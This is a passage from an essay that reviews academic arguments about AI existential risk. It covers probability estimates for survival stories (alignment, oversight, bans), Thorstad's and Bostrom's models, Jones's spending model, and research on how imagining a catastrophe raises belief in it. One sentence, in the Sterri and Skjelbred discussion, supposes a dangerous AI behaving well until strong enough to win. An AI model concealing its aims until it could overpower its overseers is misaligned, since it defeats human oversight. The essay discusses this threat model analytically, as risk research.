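Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties they raise make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable, and that P(doom) is at least about 5%. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still has to give alignment and oversight together at least 75% to get P(doom) down to 5%. This is less demanding than it sounds, because a 50% chance for alignment and, if that fails, a 50% chance for oversight combine to 75%. Anyone who gives each of the four stories about 53% gets a P(doom) of 5%. To get the median superforecaster's 0.38%, they would have to give each about 75%, though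 the superforecasters' estimates covered only the period to 2100.

The formula is easy to misuse by forgetting that each chance supposes the earlier stories have failed. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that because of how the layers of safety are related, someone with no evidence either way should have a higher P(doom) than they might first think. To see how much such links can matter, suppose we think the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless. Each story has a 90% chance in a careful world and a 10% chance in a reckless one. Each story taken alone then has a 50% chance, so we might copy the moderate optimist's 6.25%. But the chance that every story fails is 0.01% in a careful world and 65.61% in a reckless one, which averages to about 33%. If a ban has failed, the world is probably reckless, so alignment and oversight will probably fail too.

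In one of four commentaries on the paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Leonard Dung argues that the method tends to overestimate the danger because people may leave out ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them hostile, might stop one another from taking over, and humanity might survive even with nobody overseeing them. If the moderate optimist gave this fifth story an even chance, P(doom) would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%.

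Dung thinks the survival stories therefore give an upper limit for P(doom). Arguments that describe particular ways for AI to destroy us give a lower limit, since they may leave out other ways. He recommends using both. In their reply to the commentaries, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point in principle and are happy to add the fifth story, but doubt that they have missed much. They say that if you list all the obvious reasons why a friend might skip your party, it would be fairly bizarre for him to skip it for another. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because most of us know far more about why people skip parties than about how superhuman AI systems would behave.

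In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc attacks the premise that extremely powerful AI would destroy us. Nation states have long-term goals and often come into conflict with people, but this alone doesn't show they will wipe out humanity. The usual argument that power is useful for almost any goal doesn't establish how much power an AI would seek, or what it would sacrifice to get it. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always pursue more.

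Cappelen and colleagues reply that states restrain one another partly by threatening to retaliate, and that humanity may be unable to threaten an AI vastly more powerful than itself. They also say they claimed only that alignment may well fail, not that they had proved it will. The weaker claim is enough for their arithmetic, but it also means that someone can accept the danger without giving up on alignment.

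### Waiting for an accident

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that accidents will give us the warning we need. She borrows a distinction from Atoosa Kasirzadeh between *decisive* risks, such as a nuclear war, which strike suddenly, and *accumulative* risks, which build up as a system gradually becomes more fragile. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks spent decades reducing their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the failures that might have led to stricter rules did not happen until the whole system was close to collapse. If AI weakens society in this way, regularly testing how well institutions can withstand a shock, as central banks now do, would be better than waiting for an accident to expose the weakness.

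She also doubts that politicians would ban AI out of caution alone. Suppose they follow a rule against any decision with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each of 100 upgrades to AI adds a 0.1% chance. The rule doesn't specify whether to judge the upgrades separately or together. A politician who judges them separately will approve them all, just as the managers of the chemical plant ignored each fault. One who judges them together will see a risk of about 9.5% and refuse.

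Cappelen and colleagues answer that their model already covers accumulative risks, because they look thousands of years ahead and count any AI that could slowly destroy us as extremely powerful. They add that the cautious politicians should count the future risks that this year's decision makes more likely, since each year of development makes AI harder to give up. At some point the total will pass the limit, and the politicians should then ban AI. Cappelen and colleagues admit that it may be hard in practice to tell when that point has come, which is a serious drawback in a rule for regulators.

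Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope that an accident will bring about a ban treats the victims merely as a means of saving others. This objection doesn't apply to a regulator who loosens the rules only to promote economic growth, but that regulator has no particular reason to expect an accident big enough to bring about a ban and small enough for humanity to survive.

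In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred make a similar moral objection. They add that there may be no warning accident, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win. They would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI to build support for a ban. This could mean encouraging rapid automation, since slow job losses might not provoke enough anger. They concede that mass unemployment could also lead to authoritarian government or international conflict. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the plan would work, because past protests against automation have mostly just delayed it, and angry workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy.

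Cappelen and colleagues reply to the moral objection that they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them, only making good use of those that happen. But in the original paper they suggested that people who want to leverage accidents may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards to requiring a licence beforehand, and noted that the first rule would prevent fewer accidents. Someone who chooses the weaker rule in order to leverage accidents is allowing some that a licence requirement would have prevented.

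### The same safety work, opposite effects

Even people who agree that AI will probably destroy humanity can't choose a policy without a view of how it would happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI with harmful goals of its own, people who misuse AI, failures within organisations, and competitors who rush systems into use. These may have different causes and call for different safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for setting priorities or comparing policies.

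People also need a view about what their actions would change, and the survival stories show how much depends on this. For example, a safety technology that prevents accidents might raise by 10 percentage points the chance that oversight saves us, but lower the chance of a ban by 10 points because there would be no accidents to frighten the public.

For the alignment fan, the chance of a ban falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance that oversight works rises from 40% to 50%. P(doom) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 20.3%, down from 21.6%. For the ban fan, the chance of a ban falls from 30% to 20%, and the chance that oversight works rises from 10% to 20%. P(doom) becomes 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 48.6%, up from 47.9%. If they care only about lowering P(doom), the alignment fan should support the technology and the ban fan, who is more than twice as worried about AI, should oppose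 it.

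## If the risk is granted to be high, is reducing it worth more?

The alignment fan and the ban fan disagree because they expect different things to save humanity. Other people accept the same risk but disagree because they count different people's interests. If AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, that can be a reason to build superintelligent AI within a year, to wait half a century, or to spend nearly half of national income on safety, depending on whose lives we count. Halving that 20% risk may be worth no more than halving a 2% risk.

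### Why a higher risk may not raise the stakes

Every winter, a river has a 20% chance of washing away a house on its bank. If the house gets through this winter, its owner can expect to use it for five winters on average, counting this one. Sandbags that halve this winter's risk, from 20% to 10%, therefore gain the owner 10% of five winters, or half a winter. If the yearly risk were only 2%, a house that got through this winter would last for 50 winters on average, counting this one. Halving this winter's risk, from 2% to 1%, would gain the owner 1% of 50 winters, which is also half a winter.

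The philosopher David Thorstad applies this reasoning to humanity in *High risk, low reward*. He argues against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable and so matters far more than, say, fighting poverty. People who hold this view often think the risk is high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100. Thorstad grants their estimates and ethics but argues that their conclusion doesn't follow.

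His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only 4*v*. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999*v*.

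Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If we survive, we get this century, worth *v*, and the future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*, so the gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The starting level of risk cancels out. Cutting it from 20% to 10% gains 10% of 5*v*, and cutting it from 2% to 1% gains 1% of 50*v*, so both are worth 0.5*v*. In the threshold formula, the loss was fixed, so a higher probability always strengthened the case for a precaution. Here the loss shrinks as the risk grows, because a species in more danger has less expected future to lose.

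The pessimists' case for reducing risk is even weaker if we compare cuts of one percentage point. Going from 20% to 19% gains 0.05*v*, while going from 2% to 1% gains ten times as much. Assuming that life will keep improving raises the value of reducing risk more for optimists, because they expect humanity to be around to benefit. Suppose the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 20% a century, but 50*v* if it is 0.2%.

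Safety work can still be worth a great deal, since cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of life for all humanity. But cutting it by a trillionth is worth only a trillionth of that century, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be better.

### A short period of danger

Pessimists can reply that the danger won't last. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that some civilisations pass through a *time of perils*, when they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. Those that survive are much safer afterwards.

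Suppose the danger lasts only for this century, and the risk then drops to 0.1% a century. Surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*, whether this century's risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth 100*v*, and halving a 2% risk is worth 10*v*. Under this assumption, a higher risk this century makes safety work more valuable, as most people would expect.

Reducing this century's risk is worth much less if the danger lasts longer. Cutting it from 20% to 18% is worth 16*v* if the danger lasts for two centuries, 2.8*v* if it lasts for ten, and 0.1*v* if it lasts for fifty. (Thorstad's text gives 160*v* for two centuries, but his formula and table both give 16*v*.) Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces the danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend a lot on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year and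 will almost certainly die anyway, so they may as well enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad replies that the pessimists haven't shown why a period of high risk should be followed by safety. They think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will probably be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting such a large fall in risk. He calculates that even if countries united and protected everybody instead of only their own citizens, reducing the risk would matter at most twenty times as much to the largest country, and the pessimists' argument requires a far larger increase.

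He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But consumption causes the risk in the model, which suits climate change better than AI or engineered diseases. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, though each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

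Thorstad leaves out the reason for believing in a time of perils that matters most in the AI debate, which is that a safe superintelligent AI might end the danger by managing every other risk. He says in a footnote that this would take too long to discuss. One reader of a summary by Riley Harris complained that this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another thought Thorstad was right to leave it out, because he had still shown that the astronomical value of reducing risk depends on the time of perils, when many people had thought the two ideas were independent.

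People who think AI will soon either destroy humanity or make it safe can avoid Thorstad's conclusion, but they have to defend the prediction of safety as well as the prediction of catastrophe. To get a future worth about 1,000 centuries, they need a risk of 0.1% a century, roughly a hundredth of the 0.1% a year at which human oversight would probably fail eventually.

### Counting only people alive now

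Thorstad's calculations include everyone who might ever live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist, which he calls a *person-affecting* perspective. Even without AI, about 170,000 of these people die every day, and the rest will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

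He begins with a go/no-go model, in which we either launch superintelligence now or never do. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone's yearly chance of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live for about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as

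(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 97%, everyone has a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, or 42 years on average. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

We could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die before the launch. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level each year, and one person in 40 dies each year. At a risk of 50%, waiting a year makes success 5 percentage points more likely, but one person in 40 loses a 50% chance of a very long life, which is an average loss of 1.25 points. So people should wait. At a risk of 10%, waiting gains 1 point and loses 2.25, so they should launch. The gain and loss are equal at a risk of about 19%, so however high the risk is at the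 start, people should wait until it falls to that level and then launch.

Bostrom adds considerations to this model one at a time. The table shows how long people should wait if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and safety progress | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
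| People value each later year 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Slow safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait, because waiting then reduces the risk by less. In the simplest version, if AI never became any safer, people should launch it at once even at a risk of 95%.

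The model overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes that people die at a constant rate of one in 40 per year. If 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million die each year, which is only about 0.75% of the people alive, because most of them are young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, the balance point would be about 6% or 7%, and people who started from a 20% risk would wait about ten years instead of eight months.

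In a fuller model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build superintelligence from the time between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the real system and get its help. It is therefore often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also run informative safety tests, the launch date should depend on the results, moving earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

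People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would justify a shorter wait. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would justify a longer one, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

He also warns that a badly run pause could backfire. Secret military projects might carry on the work, or computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. A temporary pause might become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading company pausing to use up its head start on extra precautions, because that pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

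### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's paper reckless. His main complaint is that it leaves out future generations. Bostrom openly says that he leaves them out, but Häggström regards the statement as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the recommendations if anyone objects.

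Counting future generations can greatly change the answer. If a planner cares only about whether humanity survives, dangers other than AI have a 0.01% chance of wiping us out each year, and a successful launch would remove those dangers, then she loses about 0.01 percentage points by waiting a year, instead of about 2. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, she should wait about 51 years, until it is below 0.1%. In 2003, Bostrom himself argued that very long delays could in theory be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist.

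Even a modest concern for future people changes how long it makes sense to wait. One reader suggested assuming that people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, they would then wait nearly 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion, but it raises the question of consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, whereas a few companies could launch superintelligence on everybody's behalf. Häggström thinks they should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In reply to a similar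 objection, Bostrom has said that working out what would be good for the patient doesn't settle who should decide.

Other readers worried about how people would use the paper. They expected enthusiasts to quote the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan as general advice, and to mention the restriction to existing people only when challenged. Häggström has nightmares about policymakers reading it. The subtitle of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does say "Existing People", and in a note at the top of the online version, Bostrom says that he set the impersonal analysis aside to save space and that other factors matter too. But in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without qualification, so a reader who quotes that sentence leaves out the moral premise the advice depends on.

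Bostrom agreed that people might well misuse the paper in this way. He said he doesn't think the person-affecting perspective is the whole truth about ethics, but that it is worth working out what each plausible moral view implies before combining them. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

Another reader noticed that the go/no-go model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everybody dies and a certainty that 97% of people die. Hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be worse than letting a technology develop, and that if 97% of people were certain to die, victims and survivors would have very unequal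 lives. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they are also reasons not to base the decision on life expectancy alone.

### How much should we spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also begins by counting only people alive now. He assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much Americans should pay to make it safer.

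Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies put on a life when they design safety rules. Economists get figures like this from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

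But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and safety spending might remove only part of it. In his main case, Jones assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and that no amount of money could remove more than half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

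| Assumption | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

Jones doesn't know the true values, so he ran 10 million simulations with different combinations, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending nothing is best if the risk is below about 0.25%. The sceptics who put the risk at 0.12% could therefore accept his method and still oppose the spending. According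 to DT Next, actual spending is 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

In Jones's model, unlike Thorstad's, a higher risk justifies more spending. Jones assumes the danger comes only once, and he counts people who have a few decades left to live, so dangers in later centuries hardly affect what they stand to lose.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called Jones's paper "admirably bold", but in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* he questioned its rough estimate of how much safety money can buy. He also questioned the surveys of AI researchers that economists use to estimate the risk, since overconfidence or question wording can distort the answers. And when people don't know the probabilities, they may want to prepare for the worst plausible case instead of the average one, which could justify spending more.

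Lashkari also doubted that safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for making AI safer would affect how fast companies develop it. He asked whether human extinction is only as bad as the deaths of all the individuals, as Jones's main calculation assumes.

A reader of the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (a factor of more than 1,000) raised a more basic worry. Many people who try to reduce the risk from AI accuse others in the field of increasing it. If they are right, some of the money would make things worse, like the climber's chalk, and Jones's model doesn't account for that.

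### The three compared

| | What he supposes | Whose welfare counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | A 20% risk of extinction in every century | Everyone who will ever live | Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, the same as if the risk were 2% |
| Bostrom | A 20% risk if we launch now, falling by a tenth each year, and very long lives if we succeed | People alive now | Launch in about eight months |
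| Jones | A single 1% risk in ten years' time | Americans alive now | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety |

At a 20% risk, twice the highest figure Jones considered, his formula gives safety spending of about 46% of GDP a year. Bostrom's calculation, with the same risk and also counting only people alive now, favours launching AI within the year. The results differ because Bostrom includes the centuries of life that people might gain from AI, while Jones takes AI development for granted and asks only about safety. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates.

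A government could follow both kinds of advice. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and heavy spending makes it fall by half each year instead of by a tenth. People in Bostrom's simplest timing model would then wait 2.6 years instead of eight months, but they would launch at a risk of about 3% instead of 19%.

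## Does supposing a catastrophe turn into believing in it?

Thorstad, Bostrom and Jones each supposed a level of risk and worked out what followed. A reader who works through their calculations as if humanity had a 20% chance of dying out may find it hard to set that number aside afterwards. The councillor has the same difficulty when she has to return to her credence of 0.2 before the vote. By then she has pictured the water in the wards and decided which patients should leave first, so 0.2 may seem too low.

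If supposing a catastrophe often leads people to believe in it, conditional framing has a serious flaw. A sceptic who says "suppose you're right" would then be conceding more than a defendant who accepts the alleged facts only to argue that they don't support a legal claim.

### How the "if" disappears

In the early 2000s, nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms, prompted much speculation about brain implants, thought-reading machines and endless life. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) found the same fault in those who looked forward to these things and those who dreaded them. They would begin a sentence with a mere possibility and end it with a consequence that needed immediate attention. By then they were treating the possibility as inevitable, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

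Nordmann's own example is immortality. He doesn't object to saying that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality from people amounted to murder. But he thinks people shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing within a relevant period is complicit in murder. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

The short version drops the "if" and asserts the conclusion without establishing the premise. It also turns the original sentence's question about murder into an accusation, and changes the accused from someone who withholds an existing treatment to someone who doubts that the treatment will ever exist. Nordmann doesn't quote anyone who makes all these changes. The closest he comes is the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing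 it by defeating ageing. De Grey could say that without believing that anyone will defeat ageing soon.

Supposing a catastrophe turns into believing in it more easily when two people are involved, because one can work out a conditional result and the other can repeat it without the condition. Readers feared this would happen to Bostrom's advice on launching superintelligence.

Nordmann also collected examples of how a forecast can seem more solid than it is. A *Guardian* article predicted that in 30 years people would expect to live to 110 and would routinely use brain implants. It said this wasn't far-fetched because it was "the most conservative of a range of scenarios". But the wilder scenarios weren't evidence for the milder one. Similarly, a 10% estimate of P(doom) may sound moderate beside Yampolskiy's 99.99%, but that isn't a reason to accept it.

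Another of Nordmann's examples is a forecast that extended a trend. Researchers had helped completely paralysed patients to spell out words on a screen by concentrating. The patients managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, at "a similar rate of progress" they might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. That phrase is ambiguous. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, patients would have reached about 22 letters a minute by 2020. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would have reached about 180,000. Nordmann's more basic objection was that steering a device by concentrating might not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts at all.

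Nordmann was much happier with the debate about global warming. People said that if the warming continued, the sea would cover the Netherlands within decades. They then asked whether the trend was real and what might stop it, rather than discussing the ethics of life under water. He thinks a forecast should always lead us to examine present conditions in this way, because they determine whether it can come true.

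This is good advice, though it doesn't rule out planning for the worst. Lempert's team at the Port of Los Angeles, for example, first supposed an extreme rise in sea level and then went back to the science.

Nordmann's objection is weaker when applied to artificial intelligence. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could well be false, and that it was therefore important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of inferring that two outcomes are equally likely because neither is certain. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration, which requires only a more than negligible chance. Nordmann also called such futures "incredible", which is itself a forecast and can be wrong. Few people would now say that about human-level AI by 2050.

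### What the attention costs

Speculation takes up time even when nobody believes it. In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, complained that ethics had now got too far ahead. Ethicists were debating privacy in a world of thought-reading machines, but most of them had overlooked advances in deep-brain stimulation, which promised great benefits for people with Parkinson's disease but could also alter moods and even personalities.

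The editors of a book on nanoethics had defended speculation by arguing that remote possibilities deserve consideration if they would be disruptive enough. They thought raising an irrelevant concern did less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the *opportunity cost*, the good that the same people could have done by working on something else.

In the threshold formula, that lost good belongs in *C*, the cost of the measure. Including it raises the threshold by an amount that depends on what people give up. A few philosophers' working hours are a small loss compared with the possible loss of humanity. If a government used a year's legislative time on a remote danger and neglected a present one, the lost good could be large.

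Nordmann and Rip also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for this ethical reflection. They did so because philosophers who debate whether to allow a machine make it more credible that somebody can build it, and it makes little difference whether the philosophers approve. Similarly, an AI company that warns that its product could end the world also tells investors that the product is powerful, although the warning may still be true.

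In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler sketched a scenario in which tiny machines that copy themselves turn the world into "grey goo". King, Whitaker and Jones report in *Speculative Ethics* that this scenario dominated the public's idea of nanotechnology, and that some environmental groups apparently used it to win support for their other concerns about technology. They add that Drexler later acknowledged that manufacturing at this scale doesn't need machines that copy themselves, so governments could avoid the danger by prohibiting them, but people went on worrying about grey goo, to the annoyance of researchers. Drexler had described what might happen under certain conditions, and many people remembered the scenario but forgot the conditions.

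Discussion of nanotechnology eventually became better informed and turned to less dramatic questions, such as whether nanoparticles are toxic. King and colleagues think grey goo had probably taken up attention that would have done far more good on those questions. They don't measure this, and another of their examples suggests that speculation isn't always the cause of such neglect. Ethicists who wrote about stem cells concentrated on whether it was wrong to destroy human embryos, and largely neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the sale of human tissue. Scientists really were destroying embryos at the time, so here attention to one present problem had crowded out several others.

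Inferring how the public responds from how ethicists spend their time is also risky. An ethicist who writes a paper on grey goo can't spend those hours on toxicity, but a newspaper reader alarmed by a story about human extinction may become more interested in what AI is doing today. We would need survey experiments to find out whether readers do react this way, because knowing that attention is limited isn't enough to tell us.

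### The case for starting early

In a 2008 defence of speculative ethics, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that some of today's pressing issues may themselves distract us from more important future ones. Rueda (2023) takes up her point in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, adding that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now. On this view, ethicists should put their effort where it will do the most good, and when a problem occurs matters only if it affects how much good they can do.

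Nordmann and Rip could accept that standard and still say that thought-reading machines fail it. A dispute about whether a forecast deserves attention soon returns to the forecast itself. Here, both sides would have to estimate how likely the machines are, how much harm they would do, and how much an early start would help.

Waiting has risks too. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why. While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they don't know where it is heading. By the time they find out, so much may depend on the technology that it is hard to change. Nordmann describes a strategy in which ethicists wait for particular problems to appear, as some did with the toxicity of nanoparticles. That works if the early problems are mild enough to learn from, but not if the first clear sign of danger is an existential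 catastrophe.

The history of genetic medicine offers evidence for both sides. In a 1999 lecture, Francis Collins, who directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute, described an imaginary visit to the doctor in 2010. A 23-year-old would take a battery of genetic tests, and the doctor would prescribe drugs based on the results to prevent heart disease. By 2010, medicine was nowhere near this. Collins had mentioned obstacles and called for urgent action on them, but according to King and colleagues they were ethical and practical ones, such as the misuse of genetic data and a shortage of trained staff. King and colleagues treat this as a case of foreshortening because he had skipped the question of whether the science would work.

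Yet they also report that the early ethical work was useful. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and health insurers might use genetic information. This work helped people draw up suitable guidelines and laws, even though the expected dates were wrong. A rule against the misuse of genetic data is worth having whether doctors can tailor drugs to our genes in 2010 or in 2040. The value of a programme to retrain every doctor by 2010 would have depended much more on the date.

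Urueña thinks Nordmann's criticisms apply only to a narrow kind of anticipation, in which people try to know what is coming and prepare for it. Other exercises present several futures so that people can see that none is fixed and ask who is promoting each one and why. These exercises would make people less likely to forget that they are only supposing a future, because someone considering three incompatible futures can't treat them all as inevitable.

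The purpose of a scenario also matters. Rueda imagined a cheap and perfectly safe pill that makes people far more moral than anyone is now. He argued that even with such a pill, a programme to fight climate change through moral enhancement would run into huge problems of cooperation. A reader can accept this argument while thinking that nobody will ever make the pill. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School proposes as a general rule that the more we have to guess about a technology's features, the more we should confine ourselves to theory and avoid practical recommendations. This is sensible if the recommendation depends on those features, but the council can decide to put the hospital's generator on the roof without knowing how high the water will rise.

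### What imagining does to credence

Nordmann's complaint is partly about psychology, and psychologists had been running relevant experiments for 30 years. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early demonstration, a 1977 study in which participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients. The researchers then asked them to explain why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or contributed to the Peace Corps. Although the participants knew the event was hypothetical, they came to think the patient was more likely to do it.

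Hirt and Markman list many later studies with similar results. In 1978, Carroll found the effect with a political election. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that imagining an event could also change what people did afterwards. Other experimenters found that asking people to explain why two things might be related made them more confident of the relationship, and that they remained so a week later.

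In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research and proposed that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for. If the assumption fits what they know, they become more confident in it, even though a rival hypothesis might have fitted just as well. Koehler concluded that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will have this effect, and conditional framing requires them to do so.

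The experiments Koehler reviewed asked people to explain or imagine an outcome. The councillors' task is slightly different, because they can plan an evacuation without explaining why the river rose. Koehler's theory implies that they will still become more confident in the forecast, but the increase might be smaller. The danger is probably greater when people suppose a forecast indicatively, because they then have to ask what made it true. People preparing for a forecast catastrophe usually need to suppose it in this way.

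Supposing a catastrophe can give someone good reason to think it more likely. A councillor who works out how the river could flood the town may remember a weak spot in the bank, and she should then worry more. Hirt and Markman ran an experiment in which participants had no such reason. They gave 307 students information about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, including four answers each had given on a test of willingness to take risks. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the test showed no link between risk-taking and success.

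Some students then had to explain why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. Both groups had read the same facts, and the researchers had assigned the explanations at random. When students estimated the true correlation between risk-taking and firefighting ability on a scale from −1 to 1, the first group averaged 0.65 and the second averaged −0.17. Students who explained nothing averaged 0.32.

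Supposing a catastrophe may not have as large an effect, and it may even have the opposite effect on doubters. In 1985 Sherman and colleagues reported that imagining a disease could raise people's estimates of their chance of catching it if the disease was easy to picture, and lower them if it was hard. Someone who struggles to imagine an AI system seizing power may likewise become more sceptical. If so, the same exercise could widen the disagreement between a worried group and a sceptical one.

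The best comparison from the AI debate is the eight-week study of concerned people and sceptics. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk barely rose, and the concerned group's fell. Neither result suggests that people come to believe whatever they discuss at length. But the participants were arguing with opponents, who kept giving them reasons to think the other outcome more likely. People who suppose a catastrophe among friends who already expect it don't hear those counterarguments.

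### Explaining a different outcome

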